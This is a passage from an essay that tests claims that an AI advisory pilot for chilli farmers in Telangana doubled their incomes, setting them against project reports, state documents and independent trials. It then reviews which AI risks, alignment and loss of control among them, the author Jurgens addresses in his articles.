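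Jurgens and Kaushik (2024), in *Farmers in India are using AI for agriculture*, reported that yields per acre rose by 21% and prices by 8%, that farmers used 9% less pesticide and 5% less fertiliser, and that net income effectively doubled. The World Economic Forum's *AI for agriculture* page puts the increase in income at about $800 per acre for each crop cycle.

These figures are at least consistent. A crop that is 21% larger and sells for 8% more brings in about 31% more money. If costs were roughly 70% of a farmer's revenue, that would double the profit, and chilli is expensive to grow.

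But farmers reported the income figure themselves, and there is no sign that anyone measured it independently. The World Economic Forum's *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023), a report on the pilot with a foreword co-signed by Jurgens, lists yield and household income among the measures to assess but gives no results for either. Its one financial result, based on early trading data, is that farmers earned about $23 more per 100 kilograms than through traditional sales channels. Staff of the Forum and Digital Green wrote the report, and they don't describe a comparison group of similar farmers outside the project. Without one, good weather or a rise in chilli prices could look like an effect of the technology. Many participants also hadn't used every tool. For example, just under 4,000 farmers had their chillies tested by March 2023.

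Niti Aayog, an Indian government think tank, later repeated the claim that earnings had doubled. It put the price increase at 11%, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Niti Aayog Lauds Telangana's AI Booster for Agriculture*, which mentions no new measurement.

Independent research on Digital Green's other programmes gives some reason for doubt. *Supporting Digital Green*, by the research organisation IDinsight, describes a review of earlier studies, including four randomised trials, which generally found that farmers learned and adopted new methods but had mixed results on yields. IDinsight also ran its own trial of a phone-based advice service with more than 2,000 cashew farmers. Those offered the service were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to report using new practices. That is a useful gain for a cheap service, but far less than doubling anyone's income. The chilli project offered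 more than advice, so it could have done better, though a result that large would need strong evidence.

Jurgens and Kaushik also described the project as longer and larger than the state's own document does. They wrote that the pilot took 18 months and that the state expanded it to 500,000 farmers in October 2023. Telangana State Technology Services' *Request for Expression of Interest For 'Saagu Baagu' Project 2.0* (2023) dates the pilot from May 2022 to March 2023 and gives 500,000 farmers as a target. In October 2023 the state was still inviting companies to apply. It offered them data and help reaching farmers but no money, so the expansion depended on whether companies would pay for it.

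### The risks he discusses, and the ones he doesn't

Jurgens's longest list of AI risks is in his 2023 article with Li. It includes job losses, malicious use, disputes over intellectual property and the danger that poorer countries will miss out. It also includes "misalignment with human values", meaning AI systems that act against what people want, and the fear that technology will become uncontrollable. Li and Jurgens give these last two only a phrase each and don't discuss how either could happen, how likely it is or what would prevent it. Their proposals for testing AI systems could help with alignment, but they present testing as a way to protect users.

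He has given more attention to cybersecurity. According to the World Economic Forum's summary of one of his articles, AI was expected to be the biggest threat to online security in the coming year because it could automate cybercrime, but it could also serve as a defence.

Neither the farming article nor the sovereignty article mentions alignment or loss of control. When Jurgens writes in the sovereignty article that control over AI development "was always an illusion", he means control by individual countries. He has written many other short pieces for the Forum and may have discussed these risks there, so the omission doesn't show that he thinks the danger is small.

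The omission leaves a gap in his argument about sovereignty. Because only a few companies can make the chips for advanced AI, a few governments could agree to limit who gets them. If advanced AI could become dangerous, that would be another reason to leave the supply chain concentrated, and arguably a stronger one than efficiency. Such an agreement would also make countries without those companies even more dependent on the countries that have them.
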